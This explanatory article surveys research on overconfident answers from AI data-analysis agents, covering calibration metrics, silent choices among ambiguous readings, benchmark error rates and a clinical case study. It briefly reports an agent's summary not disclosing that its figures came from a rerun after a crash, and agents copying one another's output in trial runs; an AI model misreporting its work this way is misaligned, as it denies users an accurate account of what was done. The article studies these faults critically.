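# Overconfident answers from AI data-analysis agents, and whether asking for clarification first reduces them

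## What does overconfidence mean for an agent that analyses data?

A data-analysis agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that answers questions about data by inspecting files or databases, writing code and running it. The user asks in ordinary language and gets back a number, a chart or a short report. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 such systems. They let people who cannot program analyse data, but these people are badly placed to check the code behind an answer, so they have to judge it largely by how sure it sounds.

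A data-analysis agent is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than is justified by how often it is right. It may state that certainty as a number ("I am 95% sure") or imply it through its wording, as when a report gives a single figure with no caveat.

### From question to answer

Most of these agents work in a loop, using the output of one piece of code to plan the next. *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two files on the 2008 US presidential election, one of results and one of polls. The agent is asked for the gap between the electoral votes Obama won and the number the polls predicted, using only the latest polls in each state and averaging them where there are several. It loads both files, picks out the latest polls, computes the prediction and subtracts 349 from 364 to get 15.

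That question settles nearly every choice in advance. Questions at work are usually shorter. Suppose a company's sales file holds these figures, where net revenue is what remains of gross revenue after returns and discounts:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Net revenue | 90 | 93 | 3.3% |

A user uploads a file with revenue columns but no growth column and asks, "What was revenue growth?" The agent then takes six steps.

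1. It reads the question and turns it into a goal, here a percentage change in revenue between two years.
2. It inspects the data: opens the file, lists the columns and finds one for gross and one for net revenue.
3. It chooses definitions and rows. Which column counts as revenue, which years to compare and what to do with duplicate or missing entries all have to be fixed here.
4. It writes code that carries out those choices.
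5. It runs the code, and revises it if the run ends in an error.
6. It reports: "Revenue grew by 20%."

The agent computed the figure correctly, but it would have computed 3.3% just as correctly had it picked the other column. The question does not say which column the user wants, and writing and running the code carefully will not reveal this ambiguity, because the program runs without errors either way.

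Some evidence suggests that wrong answers tend to come from an agent's analytical choices rather than its code. Zhu and colleagues had a language model sort 354 wrong responses by cause. Only a small fraction came from defective code; most came from faulty reasoning, such as a wrong hypothesis or stopping too early. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and models have become much better at programming since, so the share of coding errors has probably shrunk further. Rahman and colleagues found a related imbalance in how developers build these systems. Most of the 45 agents they surveyed concentrate on exploring data, drawing charts and fitting models, and neglect "business understanding", the stage at which a human analyst would find out, for example, what the company means by "revenue".

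### Three forms of overconfidence

The most familiar form is stated confidence that exceeds accuracy, as when an agent reports 95% confidence in its answers but is right 60% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three signals of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns internally to its words, the figure it gives when asked for one, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These signals can differ, so any claim about an agent's confidence has to specify which one it uses. The person who asked about revenue sees only the text. If the text is just "20%", the confidence it conveys depends on how the reader interprets an unhedged answer.

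Silent commitment is a different fault, in which the agent chooses one reading of an open question and proceeds without telling the user that there was a choice. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) study this fault in agents that build predictive models and call it "unflagged misframing". The original prompt for one task tells the agent to predict the column "count" in a bike-rental file. They rename that column "val_1", add a decoy called "val_2" with the same spread of values, and change the instruction to "predict value". An agent that picks the decoy still delivers a trained model and a well-formed file of predictions, and nothing in the file reveals the mistake. In an example from *ConDABench* (2025) that is closer to office work, a user asks for an "efficiency ratio" and the model takes this to mean output divided by input, but the user had another formula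 in mind.

The same fault occurs outside data analysis. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions put to deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. The resulting reports met the users' original needs less well, but the cited evidence supported the reports' claims about as often as before. A report can be well sourced and still answer the wrong question, just as the 20% in the revenue example is calculated correctly but may not be what the user wanted.

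When an agent silently picks one reading of a question, its stated confidence also becomes ambiguous. If it reports 20% with 99% confidence, the 99% may be right for the arithmetic but is far too high for the chance that 20% is what the user wanted. Suppose half the people who ask this question mean gross revenue and half mean net. An agent that always uses gross will be right half the time, however well it programs, so it should state 50% confidence.

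An agent can also draw conclusions stronger than the statistics allow, even when the question is perfectly clear. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that compared the scores eight rating providers gave to companies, using only 17 ratings of five companies. For some pairs of providers, it reported correlations of exactly plus or minus 1, based on just two companies that both had rated. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation has to be plus or minus 1 unless a provider gave both companies the same score. The agent also gave a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 13.3 for the spread of scores within a company, based on only five companies. An agent would make a milder version of this error with the revenue file if it said "revenue is growing at 20% a year", because two years of data cannot establish a trend.

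Ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with an answer key) are poor at catching this last fault. According to *Fisher-R1* (2026), a large share of them test whether an agent can answer factual queries about a dataset, such as the mean of a column, or build a predictive model. An agent can score well on these tests and still draw unwarranted conclusions from a small sample. Asking the user a question would not help much either, since the user cannot supply the missing companies.

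### Putting numbers on it

Measuring stated overconfidence requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. Three measures based on these recur in the research.

The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are correct. A positive gap means overconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at the mismatch level by level. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and share correct within each bin, ignores its sign, and averages over the bins, giving each a weight in proportion to the number of answers it holds:

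ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose an agent answers ten questions and gets six right. It could have stated its confidence in any of these ways:

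| Confidence stated on the ten answers | Calibration gap | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on five (four right), 0.3 on five (two right) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.95 on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

With 0.9 confidence on every answer and an accuracy of 0.6, the gap is 0.3. With mixed confidence, the average is again 0.6, so the gap is zero, but only because two errors cancel out. The agent is right on 80% of the answers it gave 0.9 and on 40% of those it gave 0.3. ECE reveals these errors because it measures each group separately. Each half is off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. The same agent's AUROC is calculated by pairing each of its six right answers with each of its four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie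 in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

An agent that states 0.6 confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to recheck. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings ECE to zero while giving right and wrong answers identical scores. In the paper's experiments, training a model on mathematics problems with a reward that penalised miscalibration had a similar effect, lowering its ECE without raising its AUROC. The model had shifted its confidence among a few habitual values so that the average was closer to its accuracy.

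*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) contains an even plainer case, again from outside data analysis. GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions and got 296 right. Its average confidence, taken from the model's internal probabilities, was 0.973, which was 0.438 above its accuracy. Recalibration brought that gap down to −0.003, so by this measure the overconfidence had gone. But the scores were no better at picking out the 258 wrong decisions, with an AUROC of 0.644 before recalibration and 0.623 after.

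An agent's confidence can also be far too high and still separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that gives 0.99 confidence to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones is grossly overconfident, but a user who rechecked everything below 0.97 would catch every error. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a less extreme version across several model families, whose confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well while their expected calibration error (ECE) stayed high.

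Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width by default, as does the table above. *Know When You're Wrong* uses ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. With ten answers, each of those bins holds one answer, and the ECE of the agent that always states 0.6 rises from 0 to 0.48. Ten answers are far too few for ten bins, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that published values also depend on binning choices that researchers rarely justify.

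They also rate AUROC as less useful in deployment than calibration, since it ignores whether the confidence figures match actual accuracy. That seems right for a reader who takes "90% sure" at face value. For a system that has to decide which answers deserve a warning, it matters more that correct answers rank above wrong ones in confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a simulation with a mediocre AUROC of 0.71, the same as that of the mixed-confidence agent in the table. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

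All three measures assume that each answer can be marked correct or incorrect, but when a question is ambiguous, someone has to choose which answer to count as correct. If the answer key for the revenue question gives 3.3%, then 20% counts as an error. Stoisser and colleagues acknowledge that the intended reading is a convention used for scoring, and hold that a good agent should notice the ambiguity rather than try to guess the key.

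### Which ambiguities deserve a question

Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (November 2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, give reasons to doubt that an agent should ask for clarification whenever a question has more than one reading. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. A user who leaves something out may be relying on the system to fill it in sensibly. The paper's framework divides questions about data into three classes.

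A question is unambiguous if it has only one reading once the system applies common conventions. For example, someone who asks for the highest mountain means the highest in the world.

An agent may still be able to resolve an ambiguous question by reasonable inference. "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" doesn't specify which years to cover or which months count as summer, but there are sensible options, and the user has in effect left the choice to the agent. Similarly, an analyst asked for the "relationship" between two variables could use either of two standard measures of correlation.

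An unresolvable question gives the system nothing to choose by. "What is the average temperature?" names no place, and no convention supplies one.

Gomm and colleagues then sampled 500 questions from each of 15 datasets commonly used to test systems for table questions, database queries and data analysis (two of the datasets hold fewer than 500). They had GPT-5 judge whether each question made five things clear: the things it was about, the period, the domain, the aim of the analysis and the method. A question had to pass on all five to count as unambiguous. Only a small fraction did, especially in DA-Code and DA-Eval, two benchmarks of complex analysis that come closest to the work of a data-analysis agent. Often the method was clear but the data to apply it to were not. An expert who reviewed 148 of the judgements agreed with 95% of the final labels. However, the expert corrected GPT-5's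 labels rather than labelling the questions blind, which tends to raise agreement.

These results do not directly show how often an agent that already has the data file faces a real ambiguity. The study assumed that the system must first find the right table among all the tables in the world, so a question that gave its period only as "in the dataset" was not specific enough. Most users of data-analysis agents supply the dataset, which removes much of the doubt about which data they mean. Some doubt remains, and inspecting the file can add to it. For example, "revenue" may seem clear until the agent finds two columns that could match it. The analysis also does not show how many of the ambiguous questions need an answer from the user, because it does not separate out those that can be resolved without one.

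This finding does show why ambiguity alone is a poor reason to ask a question. If few of the questions in the standard tests are unambiguous, an agent that asked about every ambiguity would ask nearly all the time, about matters its users expect it to handle. Gomm and colleagues would have the system make the reasonable choices itself and disclose them, and consult the user where no reasonable choice exists. Some of the overconfidence these tests detect may also be an artifact of the answer key, because most of the datasets accept one answer per question, and an agent that makes a sensible choice different from the annotator's is marked wrong.

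Stoisser and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an agent asks for clarification if, and only if, the prompt and data allow more than one framing of the task. The two positions are closer than they look, because *Ambig-DS* keeps an ambiguous task only if resolving the ambiguity would change a choice a competent analyst has to make, and with columns called "val_1" and "val_2" there is no convention to fall back on.

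In the revenue question, gross and net are both well-defined, reasonable options, so Gomm and colleagues' definitions allow the agent to pick one and say so, while the stricter rule requires it to ask. The case is awkward because the two answers, 20% and 3.3%, are far apart, and the distinction between resolvable and unresolvable questions doesn't depend on that gap. If net revenue had risen from 90 to 107, net growth would have been 18.9%, and few users would have cared which column the agent used. A workable rule probably has to depend on how far apart the candidate answers are as well as whether a sensible default exists. An agent that has the data can often measure the gap by computing both answers.

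### Where the remedies enter the loop

A clarification pre-check is a step before the analysis in which the agent looks for missing information and may ask the user a question. It belongs after the agent has inspected the data and found the two revenue columns, but before it has chosen one of them. Stoisser and colleagues build their test this way, letting the agent explore the files but not fit a model before it writes its question. In the revenue case, the agent asks "gross or net?", the user replies "net", and the report gives 3.3%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class ambiguity in the input as irreducible uncertainty, for which the appropriate response is to abstain. A model working alone cannot reduce it, because further analysis of the file will not show what the user meant, but the user can resolve it with a one-word answer.

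Assumption disclosure means telling the user, before or with the answer, what choices the agent made on their behalf about definitions and which rows to include. The user normally learns of these choices in the report: "Revenue grew by 20%, measured on gross revenue; on net revenue the figure is 3.3%." No one has to wait for a reply, but the user has to read the sentence and see why it matters. Wen and colleagues classify the behaviour of research agents in a similar way: an agent may ask the user, state an assumption and continue, or continue with no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

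A low-certainty flag is a warning attached to an answer after the code has run, when some signal suggests the answer is likely to be wrong. The signal might be the agent's stated confidence or disagreement between several runs of the same analysis. Either can miss a silent commitment to one interpretation. *ConDABench* notes that a model tends to settle on the same interpretation each time. Five runs of the revenue question may therefore all return 20%, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the answer is right.

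The remedies also differ in whether they aim for fewer wrong answers or better-calibrated confidence. In the earlier example, the agent states 0.9 confidence on all ten answers and gets six right. If clarifying questions raise that to eight, the calibration gap falls from 0.30 to 0.10, but AUROC stays at 0.50, meaning the agent is no better at telling which answers are wrong. If a flag instead picks out three of the four original errors, the user has a good idea of which answers to recheck, but the agent still gets only six right.

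## How often are the answers wrong, and how sure does the agent sound?

Three capable data-analysis agents got between 43% and 52% of their answers wrong on the Data Agent Benchmark, a 2026 test that imitates the messy data companies hold. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which researchers at UC Berkeley and the company PromptQL built after studying how firms in six industries use such agents. It now has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and every question draws on more than one database. In 73% of the questions, the identifiers that should link the databases are in poor or mismatched formats, and in 84% the agent has to extract a value from free text.

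One question, for example, is which English-language books in the category "Literature & Fiction" have a perfect average rating of 5.0. One database describes the books and another holds the reviews. A book's language appears only inside a text field, and its "book_id" in the first database is written differently from its "purchase_id" in the second. To answer, the agent has to find the language, match the two identifiers and average the ratings.

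Each agent tried each question five times. The main score, pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged so that every dataset counts equally. GPT-5.5 scored 57%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. GPT-5.5 got 70% of the questions right at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and failed all five times on the other 30%. The questions it always failed account for 30 of its 43 percentage points of error, or about 70% of its wrong answers, so a second attempt would not have corrected most of its errors.

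Ambiguous wording probably explains few of these failures. The benchmark's builders checked each other's questions, and when two disagreed because of the wording, they rewrote the question until another author could solve it without being unsure what it meant. They concede that some ambiguity may remain. Everyday questions often involve simpler data, but they contain the kind of ambiguity that the builders tried to remove.

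Scores have since risen a lot on a smaller set of questions. An earlier version of the benchmark had 54 questions on 12 datasets. When Ma and colleagues gave three models the same simple harness (the software that manages a model's tools and context) and the 54 questions that cost least to run, GPT-5.2 scored 29%, Claude Opus 4.6 55% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60%. In *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension*, Torres and Mills (2026) report 94.67% on a 54-question set for a system built on the newer Claude Opus 5. The system ranked first of 40 entries on the benchmark's leaderboard when they submitted it. Their harness scored 84.13% without its main addition, a trained component that learns what role each column plays in a dataset. For example, it can learn that "buyer_id" in one system and "customer_id" in another both identify customers.

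The 94.67% warrants some caution because it comes from a company's own preprint about a proprietary system whose code the company has not released, although Torres and Mills report outside validation of the results. It also can't be compared directly with the 57%, because the larger set contains much harder material, including a collection of software-vulnerability records on which no agent exceeded 18%. Still, the range on the 54 questions, from 29% to about 95%, shows that the error rate depends on the combination of model, harness and data.

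*DSAgentBench* asks agents to complete whole data-science workflows on a real computer. The best of 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.70% of the tasks, another figure in the middle of that range. Many of the failures involved operating the computer or coordinating its tools, which a user is more likely to notice than a believable wrong number.

### Wrong answers from code that runs

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort a sample of failed attempts by cause. Among attempts that finished and returned a wrong answer, 57% had a sound plan and the right data but made a mistake carrying out the plan. In one, the agent searched a text field for "MALE", which also matches the last four letters of "FEMALE", and so recorded the wrong gender. Another 31% followed a plan that could not have produced the correct answer, such as averaging the average ratings of books when the question called for an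 average over all individual reviews. Another 11% used the wrong data, and all three kinds of mistake can occur without triggering an error message.

The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. A human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on 20 of 30 attempts, and when GPT-5.4 did the sorting, faulty execution accounted for 44% and faulty plans for 42%.

Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, found a different mix of failures with a newer model. They ran three generations of OpenAI models as general coding agents on the Data Agent Benchmark and a second set of database questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, scored over 35 percentage points higher on the benchmark than o3, from early 2025. Failures in running code or tools became less common as the models improved. Over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from misreading the task, choosing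 the wrong table, field or metric, or matching records incorrectly.

These two accounts don't match exactly because their categories differ. The "incorrect plan" group of Ma and colleagues would include many cases that Patel and colleagues call misreadings. In both papers a language model sorted the failures, and in the second it was GPT-5.6 Sol, some of whose own failures were among them. But an experiment by Patel and colleagues supports their reading. They let the agent write a short file of notes about the databases after seeing 12 sample questions, and with these notes its accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 19 points. The model had not changed, so a good part of its trouble must have been ignorance of the data rather than weak programming. The gain that Torres and Mills got from teaching their system the roles of columns fits the same explanation.

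Agents can also do less checking when they don't know the data is flawed. In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the agents hints about defects in each dataset. One dataset on government spending had a corrupted linking column that needed repair row by row. With the hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 48.9. Without it, the averages fell to 39.4 and 22.7, and both agents missed the corruption and returned wrong answers. A short run with no apparent problems may therefore mean that the agent missed a flaw in the data.

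More warnings alone would not have solved this. On a question about customer records, one agent found the correct answer, then applied a hint warning of corrupted identifiers, which was relevant only to other questions, and changed its answer to a wrong one. Across the whole benchmark, removing the hints changed each agent's accuracy by no more than four points, and two of the three agents became slightly more accurate.

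### One clinical analysis, many times over

A benchmark score usually covers only the final answer. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, follows an agent through each stage of a real analysis. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital used a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. That study's data and code are public, so the researchers could check the agent's answers against its results.

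The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three modes: an ordinary chat, a coding tool that runs programs on the user's machine, and Cowork, which has the most freedom to choose its own approach. In each mode, they gave the agent three kinds of task: proposing research questions from the raw data, writing and carrying out a plan for a stated aim, and carrying out a plan the researchers had written. They repeated every combination three times in separate sessions, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen of these included an analysis, and one of those failed completely.

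| Stage | What the agent did well | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Reviewers rated the 18 questions 4.2 out of 5 for importance | Novelty averaged 3.0, and some questions needed variables the data lacked |
| Analysis plan | All nine plans chose the right statistical methods | Some were vague about how to treat particular variables |
| Running the analysis | Estimates of median time barely differed between the 17 completed runs | Wrong numbers of eyes, and variables in the model that the plan had excluded |
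| Reporting the numbers | The text matched the output of the code in nearly all runs | One summary did not disclose that its figures came from a rerun after a crash |
| Narrative summary | 8 of 17 were fully satisfactory | 7 had minor issues, and 2 had clinically meaningful errors |

The original analysis of how long eyes took to reach good vision covered 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of nine independent runs made the same mistake and covered only 5,794. These were all six runs in the chat and coding modes and one of the three Cowork runs. The code used a strict inequality, which excludes values exactly at the cut-off, so it dropped 184 eyes that should have been included.

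A reader had almost no chance of noticing from the results when the 184 eyes were missing, because the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, with or without them. The model could recall the published paper's figure of 5,978 when the researchers questioned it separately without giving it any files. Even so, the summaries reported the count that the code had produced.

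When the agent was given the researchers' detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs avoided this error and covered the right number of eyes. The plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, and explained why, but several runs included it anyway. This distorted an estimate of how much an eye's vision at the start affects its chance of doing well. In four of the eight runs, the estimate, a ratio of rates, was between 1.22 and 1.26, compared with 1.43 in the original study. The two best plans the agent wrote for itself led to the worst analyses, so a good plan did not guarantee good code.

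The two serious errors in the narratives show how sure a wrong report can sound. In one run, the agent reported that a drug was superior for an outcome on which the original study had found no difference. In another, an error in the code reversed the direction of an effect, so that eyes with better vision at the start appeared to keep good vision for a shorter time. A specialist would find that hard to believe, which was a good reason to suspect the code, but the agent called the relationship paradoxical and went on to interpret it.

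None of the original runs tested a central assumption of the statistical model, that the relative effect of each factor stays constant over time. When the researchers later asked for diagnostic checks, the agent performed them in 17 of 18 runs. The checks also exposed weaknesses in the published analysis that served as the answer key. Several variables violated the assumption there too, and the code did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. An agent can therefore match the answer key without having done a sound analysis.

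The result of eight satisfactory summaries out of 17 can't be treated as a general success rate, because the study used one dataset and one model, which newer models have since overtaken. It ran only three repetitions per condition, and a clinician judged which summaries were satisfactory. The study also evaluated how certain the agent's wording was but did not attach a probability to each answer, so its results can't be used to calculate a calibration gap. That requires experiments that ask a model how sure it is.

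### Near-certainty on table questions

The most direct measurements come from *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026). Voss gave five language models tables as text and asked questions about them, requesting an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each question. One test set used 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about Wikipedia tables. In the table of results, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

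| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Calibration gap (points) | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 23.4 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 29.2 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 29.6 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 29.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 23.5 | 0.81 |

Every model was far too confident. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but its confidence scores were the least informative because it reported near-certainty for almost every answer. The scores would have given a user little help in choosing which answers to recheck. Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same gap between confidence and accuracy, but its lower scores tended to fall on its wrong answers.

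Voss reports an expected calibration error of 0.35 to 0.64 for these models, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 in earlier work on ordinary text questions. The 0.35 to 0.64 range comes from a smoothed version of the measure. The usual version, with ten bins, gives 0.23 to 0.30, close to the calibration gaps in the table. The binned values are safer to rely on, because GPT-4o mini's smoothed error of 0.638 is more than twice its calibration gap and hard to reconcile with the other figures. The binned values are still high, but they can be compared only roughly with the results for text questions, which come from another study with other models.

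The second test set, TableBench, was much harder. Its 836 questions cover numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis, and the models got only 27% to 37% of them right when they answered once. Binned calibration error for their stated confidence rose to between 0.32 and 0.64, because their confidence did not fall nearly enough to match the difficulty of the questions.

### Five ways of measuring confidence

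Voss then compared stated confidence with four other ways of getting a score. Two of the five methods rely on the model's judgment of its own answer.

Stated confidence is the simplest. The model supplies a percentage along with its answer, in a single call.

A method called P(True) calls the model twice. The model first answers, then receives the question "Is your answer correct?" The confidence score is the probability it assigns to the answer being correct.

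The other three methods estimate confidence from variation between answers. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question five times, with some randomness in its word choice, and confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer. If four of the five agree, confidence is 0.8.

Semantic entropy uses the same five responses but takes account of how the dissenting answers are spread. It groups matching answers and computes

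confidence = 1 − H ÷ log₂ N

where N is the number of responses and H is the entropy of the groups, a measure of disagreement that is zero when all the answers match. With four matching answers and one different one, H is about 0.72 and log₂ 5 is about 2.32, which gives a confidence of 0.69. Five different answers give zero.

Multi-Format Agreement is Voss's own proposal. It presents the same table in four common formats, Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, and asks the question once for each, with the randomness turned off. These formats arrange the same cells with different punctuation, so no information changes. The confidence score is the share of formats that lead to the most common answer:

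c = (number of formats that give the most common answer) ÷ K

where K is the number of formats, here four. If three formats lead to "3.3%" and one to "20%", the system answers "3.3%" with a confidence of 0.75.

### Why agreement was more informative

On TableBench, the agreement methods all did better than the self-assessments, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 against 0.42 to 0.77. For Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and self-consistency 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest AUROC, 0.42 under P(True), which means it tended to score its wrong answers slightly higher than its right ones.

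Results on WikiTableQuestions were more mixed. Format agreement raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.74 for Llama and from 0.54 to 0.75 for DeepSeek-V3. It also seems to have helped GPT-4o a great deal, from 0.52 to 0.78, but Voss tested format agreement for that model on only the first 500 questions, so the two figures are not fully comparable. For Gemini, stated confidence did better than format agreement, with 0.81 against 0.78, which suggests that models can sometimes judge their own answers about tables.

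The general pattern is partly due to how the models use the confidence scale. If nearly every answer gets more than 95%, the answers can only be ranked by small differences in confidence, and for most models those differences carried little information. Agreement depends instead on whether the answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter. A model that reads the correct cell from a table should do so whether commas or HTML tags separate the cells. If its answer changes with the format, the model has probably picked up on some surface pattern, and the answer deserves less trust.

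Accuracy closely followed agreement among the four formats. Answers were right more than 85% of the time when all four agreed, and less than 40% of the time when fewer than three did. Voss's simpler explanation is that the formats agree more often on easier questions. This means agreement is not direct evidence of good reasoning, but it is no less useful for deciding which answers to recheck.

Using the most common answer also made the models more accurate, by one to nine percentage points. Better accuracy and lower confidence narrowed the calibration gap, but for four of the five models, average agreement was still 10 to 17 points above accuracy. Gemini was the exception, with 72.9% agreement and 74.1% accuracy. A user who treated agreement across all four formats as certainty would therefore still have been overconfident.

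Rescaling the models' stated confidence reduced overconfidence but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. For Llama, standard recalibration cut expected calibration error from 0.315 to less than 0.05 but left AUROC at 0.518, since it lowered the scores without changing their order. Voss raised AUROC to 0.619 by including table size and question complexity in the recalibration. This helped because a lookup in a small table is safer than a calculation over a large one, but the agreement methods did much better. Combining all three did best, with an AUROC of 0.819 for Llama on the test where self-consistency alone had 0.742. The combination requires at least nine model calls per question.

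These figures may not hold directly for current data-analysis agents. Voss is a single independent researcher, and his code is available only on request. The models are old; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. WikiTableQuestions has been public since 2015, so some of it was almost certainly in the models' training data, which may have inflated both their accuracy and their confidence. This is less of a concern with TableBench, which dates from 2025, and the models showed the same overconfidence on it.

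More importantly, none of the models ran code. An agent that opens a spreadsheet with a program never reads most of the cells as text. Saving the file as JSON instead of CSV would mostly change the line of code that loads it, so we would probably learn little about whether the later calculation is right. The nearest equivalent is to repeat the whole analysis, but this detects only errors that vary from run to run, not those the model tends to repeat. In the clinical study, seven of the nine runs gave the same wrong answer of 5,794 eyes. If confidence were measured as the share of runs that agree, that answer would have scored 0.78 over all nine runs and 1.0 over the six in the chat and coding modes.

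### What running the code can reveal

Agents that act on their own can be even more overconfident than models that answer from a table. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), some coding agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. This 55-point gap is nearly twice the largest gap Voss found on WikiTableQuestions. The agents were tested on programming tasks, so the result doesn't measure overconfidence in data-analysis agents, but it is evidence against the idea that overconfidence disappears once a model can use tools.

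The effect of tools on calibration seems to depend on the kind of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made calibration worse, whereas code execution improved it. A plausible explanation is that a search nearly always returns some text on the subject, which the agent may treat as support for its answer. Code can fail to run, and that gives the agent a definite reason to lower its confidence.

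How much reason the agent has to doubt its answer after running the code depends on the mistake. In the revenue example, if the agent misspells a column name, the program stops with an error message and the agent corrects it. If it divides the wrong way round and gets a fall where the file plainly shows a rise, the program runs, but the agent can notice the error by comparing the result with the data.

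Some faulty calculations are harder to find. The search for "MALE" that also matched "FEMALE" produced no error message, but a count by gender would have shown far too many men. The missing 184 eyes were harder still to notice, because 5,794 looks normal unless one expects 5,978 or checks the condition at the boundary. In each of these cases, the evidence needed to catch the mistake is in the data, the plan or the code, so an agent that runs more checks has some chance of finding it.

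No such evidence exists when the agent picks gross revenue and the user meant net. Computing both growth rates would show that the choice matters, but the agent will do that only if it has identified the choice.

Running code can widen the gap between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy on ambiguous questions. Take again the agent that always uses gross revenue when half of its users mean net. Suppose it gets the calculation right 90% of the time without running code and 99% of the time with it. Its answers are then what the user wanted 45% of the time without code and 49.5% with it. If the agent bases its stated confidence on the calculation alone, that confidence rises from 90% to 99%. The gap therefore grows from 45 points to 49.5, even though the agent is more accurate.

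## Why do agents choose one reading of a question without saying so?

In the revenue example, the choice between gross and net moved the answer from 20% to 3.3%. Answers can vary even more in real analyses. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, measured this variation by giving 150 agents the same task. The agents were copies of Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that reads files and writes and runs programs. A hundred used the model Sonnet 4.6 and fifty used Opus 4.6. They analysed a dataset of more than 7 billion rows covering ten years of trading in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

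Each agent tested six hypotheses, all of the form that some feature of the market had not changed between 2015 and 2024. For each hypothesis, the agent had to propose a measure, briefly explain the choice and estimate the average yearly change. The agents worked in isolation because some had found and copied one another's output in trial runs without it.

The spread in the table is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the 150 estimates, the range that contains the middle half.

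| Feature of the market | Median estimate (% a year) | Spread (points) | Most influential choice | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Volatility within the day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Which statistic, and whether to keep its sign | 17% each |
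| Realised spread (a dealer's gross profit on a trade) | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight the trades | 14% |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which of three measures | 62% |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |

Trading volume is the closest parallel to the revenue question. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found that it grew about 6.1% a year. The other sixty counted shares and found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Both groups calculated correctly. The fund's price rose steeply over the decade, so the value of trading could grow while the number of shares traded fell. Results varied little within each group, with a spread of 0.25 points for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

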